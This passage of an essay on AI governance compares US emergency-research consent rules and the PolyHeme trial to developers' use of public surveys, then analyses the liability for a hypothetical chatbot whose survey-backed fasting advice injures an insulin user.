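American rules on emergency medicine address more directly how consulting a community relates to being responsible to it. A patient who arrives unconscious after a car crash cannot consent to an experimental treatment. Federal regulation 21 CFR 50.24 allows researchers to include her anyway, but only if her life is in danger, the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, getting consent is not feasible, and the research offers her the prospect of direct benefit.

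The researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the study will take place and from which the patients will come, and publish their plans and the risks before the study starts and the results afterwards. The institutional review board, the committee responsible for protecting research subjects, must still find and document that the study meets the conditions. The community's support doesn't replace the board's judgment, and it doesn't count as consent. An independent committee monitors the data, and the researchers must tell the patient or her family about the study as soon as they can, so that she can leave it.

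Researchers used this rule to test PolyHeme, a blood substitute, on badly injured Americans between 2003 and 2006. They held community meetings beforehand, and residents could opt out by wearing a bracelet. About 13% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with about 10% of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. Critics questioned whether the trial should have continued in hospitals where real blood was available. They put that question to the company, the doctors and the review boards, because it would have been absurd to ask the people who had attended the meetings.

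The rule is a good model for AI developers because many of the people a chatbot affects can't consent either. It requires consultation but still leaves a named body with the duty to refuse. A developer could require a safety board's approval for each contested rule. The board would read the survey but judge the rule on its merits, without treating the survey as permission.

### Whether a developer has used public input as a defence

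No AI developer appears to have used public input as a defence to a legal claim. Developers have relied on other arguments. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before his death, sued OpenAI, and the company's lawyers argued that he had misused the product and breached its terms.

The absence of a legal defence based on public consultation is weak evidence about what developers would like to argue, since there have been few consultations to cite. Such a defence would also be risky. A claimant could ask the court to order the company to hand over the survey questions, the proposals it rejected and any staff warnings. A company that had refused some of the public's proposals would then have to explain why it felt bound by the one it cited in its defence.

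### A popular rule that injures someone

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people how its chatbot should answer adults who want to fast for five days. 800 prefer that it give a plan without telling the reader to see a doctor, because they find such advice patronising. The developer's medical adviser has warned that fasting can be dangerous for people who take insulin, because their blood sugar may fall too low, but the survey did not mention this. The developer has not promised to follow the result, but it does so and releases the chatbot in Europe in January 2027. A man who takes insulin follows the chatbot's plan, collapses and spends a week in hospital. His injury costs him €40,000 in treatment and lost earnings.

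The developer must explain its decision to the man. If its model is among the most powerful, the developer may also have to report the incident to the European authorities. It can mention that 80% of participants supported the rule, because this is true and helps explain the decision. But it must add that it wrote the question, knew about the danger, left it out, and was free to reject the answer. The participants don't owe the man an explanation, because they didn't know about the warning and had no reason to think that the developer would ignore its own adviser.

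The developer should also compensate him. Under the new directive, he would argue that software trained to omit a vital warning is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, and the developer would reply that the software's answer was only information. If he won but the court found him a quarter to blame, perhaps because he had ignored his own doctor's advice, he would get €30,000 of the €40,000. The participants' votes would not reduce this further. If the 800 anonymous supporters had to pay the €40,000 instead, each would owe €50, and he would first have to identify and sue them. If his claim under the directive failed, he could still try to prove negligence under national law, where the adviser's warning would be his best evidence.

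Only the developer can correct the chatbot, and it should restore the warning at once, without another survey, because the warning may save someone's life. It should also search its records for other people who received the same plan, contact those it can, and tell the businesses that use its model. It could then go back to the participants with the facts. They had objected to being lectured, so the chatbot could ask whether the user takes insulin or other diabetes medicines, warn only those who do, and give everyone else the plan. This would respect what most of the 800 probably cared about.

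If instead no doctor had known of the danger, and the developer had given the participants all the evidence there was, the developer would have a good excuse. The man might get no compensation, because the directive exempts most companies from liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. But the developer would still have to tell him what had happened and change the rule as soon as it learned of his collapse.
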